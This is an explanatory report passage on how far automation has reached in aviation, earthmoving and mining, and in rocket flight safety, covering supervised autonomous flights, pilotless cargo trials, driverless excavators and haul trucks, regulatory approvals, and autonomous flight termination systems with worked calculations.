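*Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (Joby Aviation, 2026) describes a Caravan aircraft's trip from Concord, California, through Phoenix, Fort Worth and Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina to the Outer Banks of North Carolina. The stages totaled 3,199 miles. Remote pilots supervised from California and from Shaw, at times from 2,323 miles away. In Phoenix, the aircraft stopped at Deer Valley, one of the country's busiest airports for small aircraft, where it had to fit in with plenty of other traffic.

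Flying between those five airports required at least four takeoffs and four landings and, at roughly 180 miles an hour, would have taken about 18 hours in the air. That much flying is enough to show that the system can handle several airports and some bad weather, but too little to reveal a fault that appears once in several hundred hours. The details come from the company, and trade reports such as AVweb's *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* largely repeat them.

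Szondy (2026), in *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed*, links the flight to an FAA experimental airworthiness certificate. Companies can get such a certificate for research or demonstrations without showing that a design meets the standards for ordinary commercial service, so it doesn't mean the FAA has judged the automation fit to carry freight with nobody aboard.

The Air Force vouches for one earlier set of flights, which it observed, though it was not neutral because it was paying for the trials and hoped to use the aircraft. In July 2025 Joby's Caravan flew every day for a week between Hawaiian islands, while a crew thousands of miles away in Guam operated it. Clouse reports that a safety pilot was on board each time and never had to intervene. Joby and Reliable had also taken part in an Air Force exercise in California in 2024, where their two Caravans flew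 47 missions and covered more than 6,600 miles between them. The average of about 140 miles a mission is close to the length of the short cargo runs that both companies have in mind.

These flights do not show what would have happened in worse conditions with nobody in the cockpit. Case makes the same point about the crossing, saying that Joby would have to show how remote oversight could cover the safety pilot's role before it could routinely fly cargo with nobody on board.

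### Civil flights with nobody on board

In late 2023 Reliable flew a Caravan with an empty cockpit. The aircraft taxied out at Hollister, took off, landed and parked in about 12 minutes, while a remote pilot commanded it from the company's headquarters 50 miles away. The Caravan is much larger than the four-seat Cessna the company flew empty in 2019, but the flight lasted no longer than the earlier one.

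Reliable's October 2026 flight at Albuquerque took place in a more demanding setting than Hollister. Daleo notes that military and civilian aircraft share the airport, and that it lies in Class C airspace, a category for busy airports where every aircraft must be in radio contact with controllers. The flight is harder to judge, however, because, according to AVweb, the FAA did not say how long it lasted or whether a safety pilot was on board. Reliable may have repeated its empty flight in busier airspace, or it may have flown there only with a pilot to help.

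Elroy Air's Chaparral is a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft that takes off vertically, carries more than 500 pounds and has no cockpit. Popa (2026), in *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana*, reports that it flew from Houma-Terrebonne Airport for a week in late August 2026, carrying packages, medical supplies, spare parts and cans of water. Air traffic controllers handled it alongside the other traffic, which at Houma includes many helicopters serving oil and gas platforms. Its route passed over houses, so a serious failure could have hurt people not involved in the test.

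Elroy called these flights "uncrewed" and "autonomous", while the FAA (2026) called the aircraft "remotely piloted". Neither description is wrong, because the aircraft flew itself with nobody inside and somebody on the ground was still responsible for it. A reader who saw only one description could easily misjudge that person's role.

AIN reports that the New York Air National Guard has flown MQ-9 Reapers, which are large military drones, from the airport in Syracuse since 2019 without a chase aircraft (a crewed aircraft that follows to watch for traffic). The drones share runways with airline flights that serve 2.8 million passengers a year. Remote crews fly the drones, so Syracuse is stronger evidence that air traffic controllers can fit aircraft with no one aboard into normal traffic than it is of what software can do alone.

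### The federal programme behind the flights

The flights at Houma and Albuquerque and some of Joby's tour are part of the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program (eIPP). An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, but the programme also accepts other new kinds of aircraft, including converted Caravans. The programme began with a presidential order in June 2025. The FAA's *Electric Vertical Takeoff and Landing and Advanced Air Mobility Integration Pilot Program* (2025), the notice that set it up, invited state, local and tribal governments to apply together with companies. In March 2026 the government chose eight projects, covering 26 states, from more than 30 proposals.

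Each project signs an agreement with the FAA that sets out the flights it will make, who is responsible for what, and which data it will share. Participants pay their own costs. The agreement gives them no authority over airspace, so they still need the usual approvals for where they fly. The FAA wants the data to help it write rules. According to RTTNews' *First Remotely-Piloted Hybrid-Electric Drone For Cargo Shipment Tested* (2026), the agency will use the flights to find gaps and improve procedures.

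An American cargo airline normally needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate shows that the FAA accepts a design, an airworthiness certificate covers an individual aircraft, and an operating certificate allows a company to carry goods or passengers for money. The type certificate usually has to come first, but under the eIPP companies can begin some commercial flights on an experimental basis before they have one, according to AIN.

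The FAA says in its fact sheet *The eIPP* that the programme is "not a mechanism to bypass certification requirements" and that any aircraft in it must already be going through type certification. Taking part therefore shows only that the FAA will allow particular flights under particular conditions, not that it accepts the design or that the company can carry on in the same way once the programme ends.

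Daleo reports in *FAA, Reliable Robotics Agree on Testing Criteria for Automated Aircraft System* that the FAA has accepted the requirements Reliable's system will have to meet, but the company still has to prove that the system meets them. Meanwhile, its airline flies ordinary cargo from Albuquerque, and its eIPP project includes planned automated flights from there to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado.

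Reliable's permission to fly cargo under the programme could run out before its certificate arrives, unless the Transportation Secretary uses his power to extend the programme. The programme runs for three years after its first project starts operating, so it will probably end in 2029. Rose expects approval for flights without a pilot on board to take at least three years from October 2026.

Wisk's passenger air taxi has no pilot on board, but in the three-year programme the company plans to start by flying conventional aircraft with pilots along air taxi routes to collect data. It hasn't ruled out carrying passengers without a pilot before the programme ends. Most projects in the programme focus on cargo and medical supplies, which AIN says involve less risk and face fewer regulatory hurdles.

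### Autoland: a certificate for emergencies

Garmin Autoland already has the certification that the automated Caravans lack, but for the much narrower job of landing a small aircraft when the pilot can't. The FAA first approved it in 2020. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start itself if it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. The software chooses an airport based on factors such as runway length, weather, terrain and fuel, then flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

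The system also uses a synthetic voice to announce the emergency and the aircraft's destination over the radio, but it can't discuss the plan with controllers, who have to move other aircraft out of the way. This works because emergencies are rare and have priority. An airport couldn't run normally if every arriving aircraft announced its plan but couldn't respond to controllers.

Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland started automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. According to the company that operated the aircraft, the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were still able to fly, but chose to leave the system in control. They therefore watched over the landing much as a safety pilot would.

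### Merlin's approval in New Zealand

Merlin, whose technology chief compared flying with driving, also fits its system to existing aircraft. In 2023 it flew cargo trials for the FAA in Alaska and obtained an air operator certificate in New Zealand. FLYING Magazine's *Merlin Labs Nabs Part 135 Air Operator Certification in New Zealand* explains that the certificate covers the organisation, so Merlin could use it for automated freight flights only after the authorities had also certified the automation. The company also agreed with the US Air Force to demonstrate the system on a KC-135, a large jet that refuels other aircraft in flight.

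### Pilotless passenger flights in China

China has certified EHang's EH216-S to carry passengers without a pilot. It is a small electric aircraft with 16 rotors and two seats. The Chinese aviation authority approved its design in October 2023 and in March 2025 allowed two companies, in Guangzhou and Hefei, to carry paying passengers. The aircraft flies a route that staff load beforehand, and they monitor the flight from a control centre on the ground.

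The companies planned to start with short sightseeing flights from approved sites. Keeping to a few known routes avoids much of what makes the Caravan's flights difficult, such as unfamiliar airports, long stretches of changing weather and mixed traffic. EHang's certificate is therefore strong evidence that a regulator can accept passenger flights without a pilot under narrow operating conditions, but weaker evidence about pilotless cargo flights between busy airports.

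### Delivery drones

Delivery drones have made far more flights than any of these larger aircraft. Zipline started by delivering blood in Rwanda in 2016 and passed a million deliveries in 2024. The US FAA gave Wing, a sister company of Google, the first air carrier certificate for a drone company in 2019, and it certified the design of Matternet's M2 drone in 2022. Many American delivery flights have also relied on exemptions from rules that assume a pilot on board.

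Delivery drones are light, fly low and stay within a small area, so they usually have less air traffic to avoid, and a crash does less damage. They can still hit obstacles, as two Amazon drones did in October 2025 when they struck the boom of a crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The kind of detect-and-avoid system that large aircraft need is meant to detect other aircraft, and it won't necessarily detect a newly erected crane.

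### Military jets and learned control

Machine-learning software has also flown a fighter jet. In 2023 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested it in the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A, but DARPA says they did not have to take over during the fights. The dogfights required harder flying than anything the Caravans do, but they took place in reserved airspace, without ordinary traffic or a busy radio frequency.

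The Air Force is also testing two jets that have no cockpit, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which it wants to send into combat beside crewed fighters. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October 2025. A YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026. The crash would be evidence against the automation if a software fault caused it, but mostly not if an engine part broke.

### Who was aboard, who supervised and on what terms

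| Aircraft | Who was aboard | Who supervised | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joby Caravan, US crossing, 2026 | Safety pilot | Remote pilot in California or South Carolina | Experimental certificate |
| Joby Caravan, Hawaii, 2025 | Safety pilot | Remote crew in Guam | Experiment, under Air Force contract |
| Reliable Caravan, Hollister, 2023 | Nobody | Remote pilot 50 miles away | Experiment |
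| Reliable Caravan, Albuquerque, 2026 | FAA did not say | Remote pilot | Experiment, within the eIPP |
| Elroy Chaparral, Houma, 2026 | Nobody | Remote pilot | Experiment, within the eIPP |
| King Air with Garmin Autoland, 2025 | Two pilots | The pilots on board | Certificate, for emergency use |
| EHang EH216-S, China | Passengers only | Staff in a ground control centre | Certificate, for approved sites and routes |
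| Delivery drones, United States | Nobody | Remote pilots | Certificates and exemptions, depending on the company |
| X-62A, 2023 | Safety pilots | The pilots on board | Military experiment |
| YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | Nobody | Military and company staff on the ground | Military experiment |

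## What excavators and haul trucks now do without a driver

Driverless trucks have carried ore in mines since 2008, and a few companies now run excavators on building sites with no one in the cab. Those excavators mostly do rough digging, and people drive most of the other machines around them. Digging has taken much longer to automate than keeping an aircraft on a steady course, which was first done about a century ago. Each scoop changes the ground the excavator has to work on next, whereas an aircraft doesn't have to deal with the air it has already flown through.

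### Why digging is hard to automate

The force that a bucket meets depends on the soil, which the software can't fully know in advance. Engineers often estimate this force with a formula known as the fundamental equation of earthmoving. Without its smaller terms, it is

F = w × (γ × d² × N₁ + c × d × N₂)

where w is the width of the bucket, d is the depth of the cut, γ is the weight of a cubic metre of soil, and c is the soil's cohesion, or how strongly it sticks together. N₁ and N₂ depend on the angle of the bucket and the friction in the soil.

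Suppose a bucket 1.2 metres wide cuts 30 centimetres deep, the soil weighs 18 kilonewtons (about 1.8 tonnes) per cubic metre, N₁ is 2 and N₂ is 3. The force is 3.9 kilonewtons (roughly the weight of 400 kilograms) in dry sand, which has no cohesion, and 47 kilonewtons (nearly 5 tonnes) in clay with a cohesion of 40 kilonewtons per square metre. These values are illustrative, and N₁ and N₂ would differ between the two soils, but the same movement can need ten times the force a few metres further along if the soil changes.

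Skilled operators notice such changes from the machine's sound, vibration and resistance, Nakamura (2026) explains in *フィジカルAIは、重機にも宿る*. Gravis Robotics, a Swiss company that automates excavators, tries to detect them by measuring engine load and hydraulic resistance.

Hydraulics add a delay because oil has to build up pressure before a cylinder moves. If the bucket is moving at 1 metre per second and the cylinders respond 0.2 seconds after a command, the bucket travels 20 centimetres before the correction begins. Under the trench-cutting rule described earlier, u = k × e, an engineer can raise k to get a stronger response, but with a delay, too high a k makes the bucket overshoot, swing back and overshoot again. Several cylinders also share the same pumps, so the boom may slow down when the arm hits clay.

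The map also goes out of date with every scoop. Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) points out that the bucket changes the terrain the system has to interpret in the next cycle. The bucket may hide the cut from the sensors while digging, and loose soil slides back into the hole afterwards. The excavator also stands on the ground it is digging, so it can tilt or weaken the edge beneath its tracks.

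On a building site, trucks arrive, surveyors walk past and other machines work nearby. At a trade show in January 2026, Caterpillar's technology chief, Jaime Mineart, said people used to consider such sites "too variable, too chaotic, too hard to map and predict" (Waldschmidt, 2026, *Caterpillar Previews 5 Autonomous Equipment Lines at CES*).

### One scoop into a truck

An excavator loads a truck by repeating a short cycle. It scans the ground, selects a cut, fills its bucket, swings to the truck, empties the bucket and swings back. It occasionally has to move to a new spot. Scripted and learned controllers handle some of these steps similarly and others very differently.

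Scripted and learned controllers both need to perceive the ground. Bedrock's equipment includes eight cameras, satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, according to The Robot Report's *Bedrock Robotics brings in $80M for construction retrofit kits* (2025). A scripted controller typically turns such readings into a grid of small squares, each with a height, and subtracts the planned height from each to find how much soil is left to remove. A learned controller can use the same grid. In an "end-to-end" system like Bedrock's, one model turns sensor readings directly into movements, so engineers do not have to define a grid or any other intermediate step.

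A scripted controller can choose a cut by calculating how much soil each possible cut would yield. Suppose the bucket holds 2 cubic metres. Soil swells by perhaps 25% when dug up, so 1.6 cubic metres of undisturbed ground will fill the bucket. A cut 1.2 metres wide and 40 centimetres deep should therefore be about 3.3 metres long. The controller can then pick the starting point from which such a cut removes the most unwanted soil. A learned controller instead picks a cut that resembles the choices of skilled operators in its training data, or one that scored well in simulation.

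Scripted and learned controllers differ most in how they fill the bucket. A scripted controller might follow the planned path until the pressure in a cylinder passes a limit, then lift the teeth slightly and carry on. This can work well in the soil the engineer set the limit for, but in stiff clay the teeth may lift too early and leave the bucket half empty. If the engineer raises the limit, the bucket may stall or drag the excavator forward. More rules can deal with clay, wet sand and buried rock, but an engineer has to think of each case and tune its rule. A learned controller can adjust the bucket's depth and angle throughout the scoop in response to many readings at once, provided its training covered similar conditions.

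The swing needs less judgement. The software has the angle to the truck and the weight of the load, so it can use scripted rules to calculate when to start braking and how high to lift the bucket to clear the truck's side. Machine learning is more useful for finding the truck, because a human driver parks it in a slightly different place each time and dust may hide part of it. Once the software has found the truck bed, it can follow a simple rule to spread the scoops along the bed and stop when the truck is full.

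Once the excavator has removed all the soil within reach, it has to move. The new spot needs firm ground, room to swing and plenty of soil that the machine can reach without undermining the ground it stands on. A poorly chosen spot wastes time on every scoop that follows.

An excavator can do the whole job of loading a truck without learned control. *A Robotic Excavator for Autonomous Truck Loading* (1999), by Stentz and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an excavator that used two laser scanners to find the truck, measure the soil and watch for obstacles. Its software decided where to dig and dump, and the researchers reported that it loaded trucks as fast as human operators. Loading trucks for months, in changing soil and on a site where the developers do not control what happens, is a harder test.

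### What learned controllers have done in trials

Two research groups came closer to that test in the early 2020s. Zhang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese technology company, reported in *An autonomous excavator system for material loading tasks* (2021) that their system could run for 24 hours without a person intervening and moved nearly as much material per hour as an experienced operator. The system combined learned models with conventional planning.

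*A framework for robotic excavation and dry stone construction using on-site materials* (2023) describes a stone retaining wall, 65 metres long and 6 metres high, that Johns and colleagues at ETH Zurich built with an automated excavator. The software scanned irregular boulders and worked out where each would fit. The wall shows that an excavator can do precise work by itself, although a research team can give one wall far more attention than a contractor could.

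In *Soil-Adaptive Excavation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Egli and colleagues, also at ETH Zurich, concentrated on filling the bucket. They trained a controller by trial and error in simulation, rewarding movements that filled the bucket without stalling or lifting the machine. They calculated the soil's resistance with the fundamental equation of earthmoving and varied the soil's properties widely between attempts. They then tested the controller on a real 12-tonne excavator in several kinds of soil. It adjusted during the scoop using only measurements from the machine itself, without any information about the soil type. This is good evidence that learning can solve the clay-and-sand problem, at least for a single scoop.

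A controller that fills buckets well may still need retraining for a new machine or task. To reduce that work, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *ExT*, first trained one model on many demonstrations of several digging tasks and then adapted it to new ones. On a real excavator, the model completed full digging cycles accurate to within centimetres and did about as well as controllers built for a single task. The researchers showed quick adaptation to unfamiliar conditions and different machines only in simulation, and a contractor with mixed soils and several brands of excavator would need that adaptation to work outdoors.

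*Large Scale Robotic Material Handling* (Spinelli et al., 2025) tested another part of the cycle with a 40-tonne machine that had a swinging grab in place of a bucket. One learned model chose where to grab a pile and another controlled the arm. The machine managed piles and loaded trucks on a realistic worksite, and the researchers reported that its precision and repeatability compared favourably with those of human operators. Loose material in a pile resists less than undisturbed ground, so the result is more relevant to loading than to digging.

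None of these trials measured how often a learned excavator needs help over months of paid work.

### Bedrock's supervised digging in 2025

Bedrock's founders came from Waymo, the self-driving car company. They started Bedrock in 2024 and were testing a machine on a real site by November. In *Bedrock Robotics announces autonomous excavation milestone* (Oitzman, 2025), chief executive Boris Sofman says the company "did not have engineers writing software to explain how to operate this machine". Engineers instead prepare data, decide how to score the model's output and test it. Sofman compares the model to a language model that produces movements instead of words, and says it learns to "emulate the best operators".

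Some of those operators work for Sundt Construction, which tried the system while preparing a 130-acre factory site in the American Southwest. Dan Green, who manages the project for Sundt, says in ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Moves Earth With Autonomous Excavators* that very experienced operators were teaching the system. Because each operator digs differently, he sees a benefit in combining the habits of several. A model that mainly imitates people will probably have some of their limits too.

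By November 2025, Bedrock's excavators had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) of earth and rock on the site, loading it into dump trucks driven by people. In its February funding announcement, Bedrock Robotics (2026) called this a "supervised autonomy deployment", so the figure does not show what the excavators could do without someone ready to take over.

Green called the machines "a tool in a much larger toolbox". Sundt planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards in total, and Green said Bedrock's excavators accounted for about 10% of the machine use on the site. People did most of the rest. Green also told Oitzman that contractors might start with this job because their best operators don't want it. Sundt's are not interested in months of repetitive digging in remote places, and he would rather use them on specialised work.

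### Bedrock's excavators with an empty cab

In August 2026, Bedrock announced that its excavators were working on customers' sites without an operator in the cab. Besides the Sundt project in Nevada, it named two large earthmoving projects, one with Champion Site Prep in Texas and one with Zachry Construction. The whole Zachry project involves 1.2 million cubic yards of earth, but Bedrock did not say how much of that its machines had moved.

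In *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026), Kevin Peterson, Bedrock's technology chief, says the excavators clear earth, cut high ground and fill low ground, prepare for foundations and make "rough cuts ahead of more detailed work". The AI model determines the movements needed to carry out the site manager's plan.

The system also checks whether it is making progress and, in Peterson's words, "it'll call home if it gets stuck". He said there was a process for dealing with such calls but did not describe it. According to Xataka's *Una empresa está creando el Tesla de las excavadoras*, a human supervisor oversees the machines and can intervene, so they are still supervised remotely when the cab is empty. Peterson's description doesn't show how often the machines need help, and one that needs it every hour would be far less useful than one that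 needs it once a week.

Peterson also qualified Bedrock's claim that it can convert an existing excavator in a day. In August, the company was using only new machines that it had equipped and tested at its headquarters. Peterson expected Bedrock to be using customers' machines by the end of the year. Older excavators may have worn parts and less reliable sensors, which matter more when nobody is in the cab to notice a strange noise.

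Finer digging is still to come. Peterson said the company was starting on "a handful of more finesse kind of work", and that teams of excavators, bulldozers and trucks would come later. Dina (2026) reports in *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* that the contractor Haydon is using the system for earthwork on a remote site in Texas and plans to test trench work and larger machines. Trenches leave less room for error than bulk digging, because the walls have to stay up and the floor usually has to match a planned depth closely.

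Bedrock says the excavators have done paid work since mid-August. Paid work is better evidence than a demonstration because a contractor has to organise a real job around the machine. Bedrock also says it has more than doubled its number of customers since 2025. Some may have signed up mainly to try the technology, so that figure does not show how much digging the machines do.

### What Bedrock has not published

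An excavator's hourly output depends on how quickly it completes each cycle and how full the bucket is:

output = (3,600 ÷ t) × V × f

where t is the length of a cycle in seconds, V is the capacity of the bucket and f is the fraction that it fills. A 2-cubic-metre bucket that comes up 90% full every 20 seconds moves 324 cubic metres an hour. If the cycle takes 25 seconds and the bucket is only 75% full, the output falls to 216, a third less. To someone watching, the two machines might look equally competent.

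Bedrock has not published t or f for its excavators, or compared their output with that of human operators in the same soil. The total of 65,000 cubic yards does not show whether the excavators worked quickly or slowly. At 324 cubic metres an hour, one excavator could move that much in about 150 hours of uninterrupted digging, but Bedrock had excavators of several sizes on the site, and any excavator loses time waiting for trucks.

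Bedrock has also not published how many excavators work with empty cabs, for how many hours, how often they need help, how often a person overrides them, or how accurately their digging matches the plan. Contractors who pay for the work presumably know some of these figures. Bedrock's deployments show that an excavator can do useful rough digging without an operator on board, but without the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether it does so more cheaply or with fewer people overall.

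### A Swiss trench

Develon, a South Korean maker of construction equipment, and Gravis Robotics put another excavator to work in June 2026 for KIBAG, a Swiss building materials company restoring a former quarry at Tuggen. The excavator's first job was to dig a trench 300 metres long, 6 metres wide and 3 metres deep, which crews will fill mainly with rock to stop the foot of a hill from slipping. If the trench's sides are vertical, its volume is about 5,400 cubic metres, roughly a ninth of what Bedrock's machines moved in 2025.

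Hub-4's *Develon reaches new milestone in Autonomous Earthmoving* reports that nobody was in the cab or steering the excavator by remote control, but a technical supervisor watched. The land belongs to KIBAG, and MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction* notes that the rules for using such machines in public places are not yet clear. KIBAG's site manager said the excavator was doing "an exceptional job", but he said so at the handover ceremony in front of the manufacturer's executives, so his verdict is weaker evidence than a record of the finished trench would be.

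Johns, who led the work on the stone wall, now runs Gravis, a company that came out of ETH Zurich. The company's control system uses learning to adjust to the ground as the machine digs, which Gravis describes as letting machines "feel the soil", according to Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings Physical AI to construction* (2026). An operator can load a site design into a tablet that shows the target shape, the boundaries and buried pipes or cables. The locations of those pipes and cables still have to come from a survey, which would not include Ana's old drain.

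Gravis expects human operators to remain. According to Moneycab's *Gravis Robotics wird zum neuesten Einhorn Europas*, a person can take control for a difficult part of the job and then hand the repetitive digging back to the software. Johns says the aim is to make each machine 30% more productive so that one operator can run several.

Gravis says it has measured productivity gains of about 30% over manually operated machines on several projects, but the comparison is hard to judge without knowing the soil, the task and the operators' skill. Even if the figure is right, most of the labour saving would come from having one operator run several machines. An operator with one machine would produce 1.3 times as much as before, and an operator with three would produce 3.9 times as much, though Gravis would have to show that one person can look after three.

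### Driverless trucks in mines

Mining companies have much more experience with driverless machines. Komatsu, the Japanese equipment maker, introduced a commercial system for driverless haul trucks in 2008, and Caterpillar's first large deployment followed in 2012 at Fortescue's iron ore mines in Western Australia. These trucks carry rock from the shovel to a crusher or a dump.

Komatsu (2026) announced in April that it had put its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class into service. The truck, which carries 290 tonnes, works at a gold mine in Nevada. The count starts in 2008, so some of the thousand may have been retired. Komatsu's customers have moved over 11.5 billion tonnes with its driverless system, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*. At 290 tonnes a load, that would be about 40 million trips, far more repetition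 than any autonomous excavator has had.

Caterpillar had 827 driverless trucks working at the end of 2025, up from 690 a year earlier, its chief executive said in InvestMETS's *Caterpillar powers on* (2026). The company had 100 in 2017 and wants more than 2,000 by 2030, according to International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025). The fleet grew by 20% in 2025 and would reach about 2,050 trucks by the end of 2030 if it kept growing at that rate, so the target is ambitious but does not require faster growth.

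Most of the recent growth in autonomous haul trucks has been in China. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 at surface mines worldwide in July 2026, including 3,843 in China. A year earlier, the firm counted 3,832, including 2,090 in China, according to GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector 2025 Industry Research* (2025). Outside China, the number rose only from 1,742 to 1,841. The totals include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers, and part of China's increase could come from GlobalData finding trucks it had missed.

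Even in mining, most vehicles still have drivers. Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* estimates that 4.2% of the trucks, loaders and drills it covers are autonomous or ready to be. Among Australian haul trucks, the share is well over 10%.

### Why mines came first

A mine can arrange its roads to suit the machines. One company controls access and keeps the public out, and trucks drive the same few routes thousands of times. The mine can map the roads precisely, keep them smooth and fit every other vehicle with equipment that broadcasts its position. A control system can then assign each truck a route and keep other trucks off the same stretch of road. Much of this is scripted automation and does not require a model that can interpret an unfamiliar scene.

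The trucks also avoid digging, the hardest part of earthmoving. A driverless truck responds to a signal from the shovel and moves into position for loading (Caterpillar, 2025), but a person usually operates the shovel. At Sundt's factory site, software did the digging and people drove the trucks. In each case the company automated the work that suited its technology and left a person to operate the other machine. That person can make up for the automated machine's small mistakes, for example by parking a little closer or waiting for a spill to settle.

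Automation also makes more financial sense at mines than on building sites. A truck that runs day and night needs several drivers to cover the shifts, often in remote places where labour is expensive, and the mine may use the same system for decades. A contractor may finish digging a building site in a few months and then have to prepare another one with different soil, roads and neighbours.

At Luck Stone's Bull Run quarry in Virginia, Caterpillar's driverless 100-ton trucks had moved more than 2 million tons by January 2026, or about 20,000 full loads, according to Waldschmidt. That month, a Caterpillar video showed excavators, loaders, bulldozers, haul trucks and compactors for building sites all working with empty cabs, but it did not show how often the machines fail.

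Bedrock says its excavators need no barriers and can work beside other equipment, which would make them suitable for sites that can't be closed off. But its known projects are large earthworks, some of them remote, so they are more like mines than the housing site where Ana digs footings. An excavator working between half-built houses, with plumbers and electricians walking about, would have much less open ground and many more interruptions.

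### Kajima's automated dam builders

Kajima, a Japanese construction company, has automated part of the work at the Naruse Dam in northern Japan. It has used more than a dozen driverless dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers to build up the dam in layers. The trucks bring a mixture of gravel, sand and cement, the bulldozers spread it and the rollers compact it. Staff in a control room prepare the work plan and monitor the machines, which carry out the plan without anyone steering them.

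Kajima's fleet coordinates different kinds of machine, which Bedrock plans to do in the future. Kajima can do this partly because the job is unusually regular. The company prepares the material itself, so its stiffness varies much less than that of natural ground. Each layer has a planned thickness, and the machines repeat nearly the same work on each one. Kajima also controls access to the area. None of the machines has to fill a bucket from unknown soil, which is the step where learned control is most useful.

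A contractor who wanted the same result on an ordinary site could either make the site more regular, by fencing off an area and doing all the bulk earthwork there before other trades arrive, or wait for excavators that can handle more variety. Large earthworks already allow the first option to some extent, because little else can start until the ground is ready.

### The work site crews keep

In all these deployments, people still do the planning and servicing that Ana did alongside her digging. Dina reports that Bedrock will spend part of its new $600 million on field teams that keep its excavators running. Automation therefore adds some jobs at the supplier while it removes digging hours at the contractor.

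Crews also keep the digging that needs the most care. On a site using Bedrock's current system, a person would still cut the last few centimetres of a foundation, dig around a live pipe and shape an awkward corner. These jobs move little earth but need frequent decisions. If the machine digs 80% of the volume, it may do much less than 80% of the skilled work, and a larger share of the operator's digging will be difficult.

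Mining companies say their drivers have moved to other work. Barrick, which owns most of the Nevada mine where Komatsu's 1,000th truck runs, describes "safer, more skilled roles", and Mineart says operators at the Virginia quarry now manage fleets of trucks. Neither company's statement gives the number of drivers before and after, so it is unclear whether all of them found new roles.

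## What rocket launches now do without a person's command

On most American launches, equipment on the rocket destroys it if it strays off course, following rules that engineers loaded before lift-off. Nobody on the ground can overrule the equipment or destroy the rocket themselves. People do most of the work around the decision to destroy a rocket, but they don't make it during the flight. By contrast, remote pilots can still send the automated Caravans new instructions, and a supervisor can intervene when a Bedrock excavator gets stuck.

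### The officer with the key

A rocket carrying hundreds of tonnes of propellant can leave the pad with a fault in its steering. To protect people below, launch sites require most large rockets to carry a flight termination system, which shuts down the engines, sets off explosive charges that tear open the propellant tanks, or does both.

For decades, a person sent the command to destroy a rocket that strayed off course. At Cape Canaveral in Florida and Vandenberg in California, the two ranges that the US Space Force runs, this person is the mission flight control officer, who still does the job for rockets without an automatic system. An instruction from Space Systems Command (2022), the part of the Space Force responsible for the ranges, describes the officer's equipment. The officer has two stopwatches and a set of displays that show radar and radio data from the rocket. One camera films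 from behind the rocket and another from the side, with an arrow on the picture showing which way the rocket should go.

The officer destroys the rocket if good data show that it is heading somewhere it must not go. The rules also cover a rocket flying so erratically that the officer judges it dangerous, even if it has crossed no limit, and one that has stopped sending reliable data and could reach a protected area. Space Systems Command expects officers to use "sound judgment" as well as follow the rules. Colonel Pat Youngson, then chief of safety at Cape Canaveral, described the final step in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*: "they would actually turn a key and destroy the rocket".

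This arrangement is slow and needs a lot of equipment. Data must reach the ground, computers must process and display them, the officer must decide, and the command must travel back. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development*, a guide for launch companies, counts the safety officer's decision time as one of the delays the rules must allow for. Ground antennas also need a clear line of sight to the rocket. At Cape Canaveral, salt air corrodes them and animals chew through the wires, Youngson said.

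### Where the rocket would land

An autonomous flight safety system (AFSS) moves the decision onto the rocket. It has its own processors and uses satellite positioning and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Inertial sensors need no outside signal, but their small errors add up, so the satellite readings keep correcting them. The system is separate from the rocket's guidance computer so that it doesn't share that computer's errors. If the guidance computer has the wrong position, it will steer the rocket off course while its own readings look normal, and a safety system that relied on those readings would miss the error.

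From position and velocity, the software works out the instantaneous impact point, which is where the rocket would land if its thrust stopped now. A simple version of the calculation treats the ground as flat and ignores the air. If the rocket is at height h and climbing at speed vz, its height t seconds after the engines stop is

h + vz × t − ½ × g × t²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The rocket hits the ground when this height reaches zero, which happens at

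t = (vz + √(vz² + 2gh)) ÷ g

During that time the rocket keeps moving forward at speed vx, so it lands vx × t ahead of its present position.

Suppose a rocket is 10 kilometres up, climbing at 400 metres per second and moving forward at 300. The fall time is (400 + √(160,000 + 196,200)) ÷ 9.81, or about 102 seconds, and the impact point is about 30 kilometres ahead. The rocket may be above an empty beach while the place in danger is a town well down the coast.

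The impact point also moves much faster than the rocket. If this rocket's upward speed increases by 10 metres per second every second and its forward speed by 15, the rocket travels about 1 kilometre forward in the next three seconds, but its impact point moves 8 kilometres.

A real system has to allow for the Earth's curvature and rotation. Air resistance also shortens the fall of light debris more than heavy debris. The Space Force's rule software can calculate the impact point with or without air resistance, according to Cherry and Russett's *Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS) Operational Release (OR) Comparison*.

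### Destruct lines and gates

Before a launch, safety analysts draw destruct lines on a map around the places they want to protect. If the rocket's predicted impact point crosses one, the system ends the flight. The lines have to leave room for debris to scatter and for any delay in responding. In the example, a three-second delay means the line has to be 8 kilometres further from the town.

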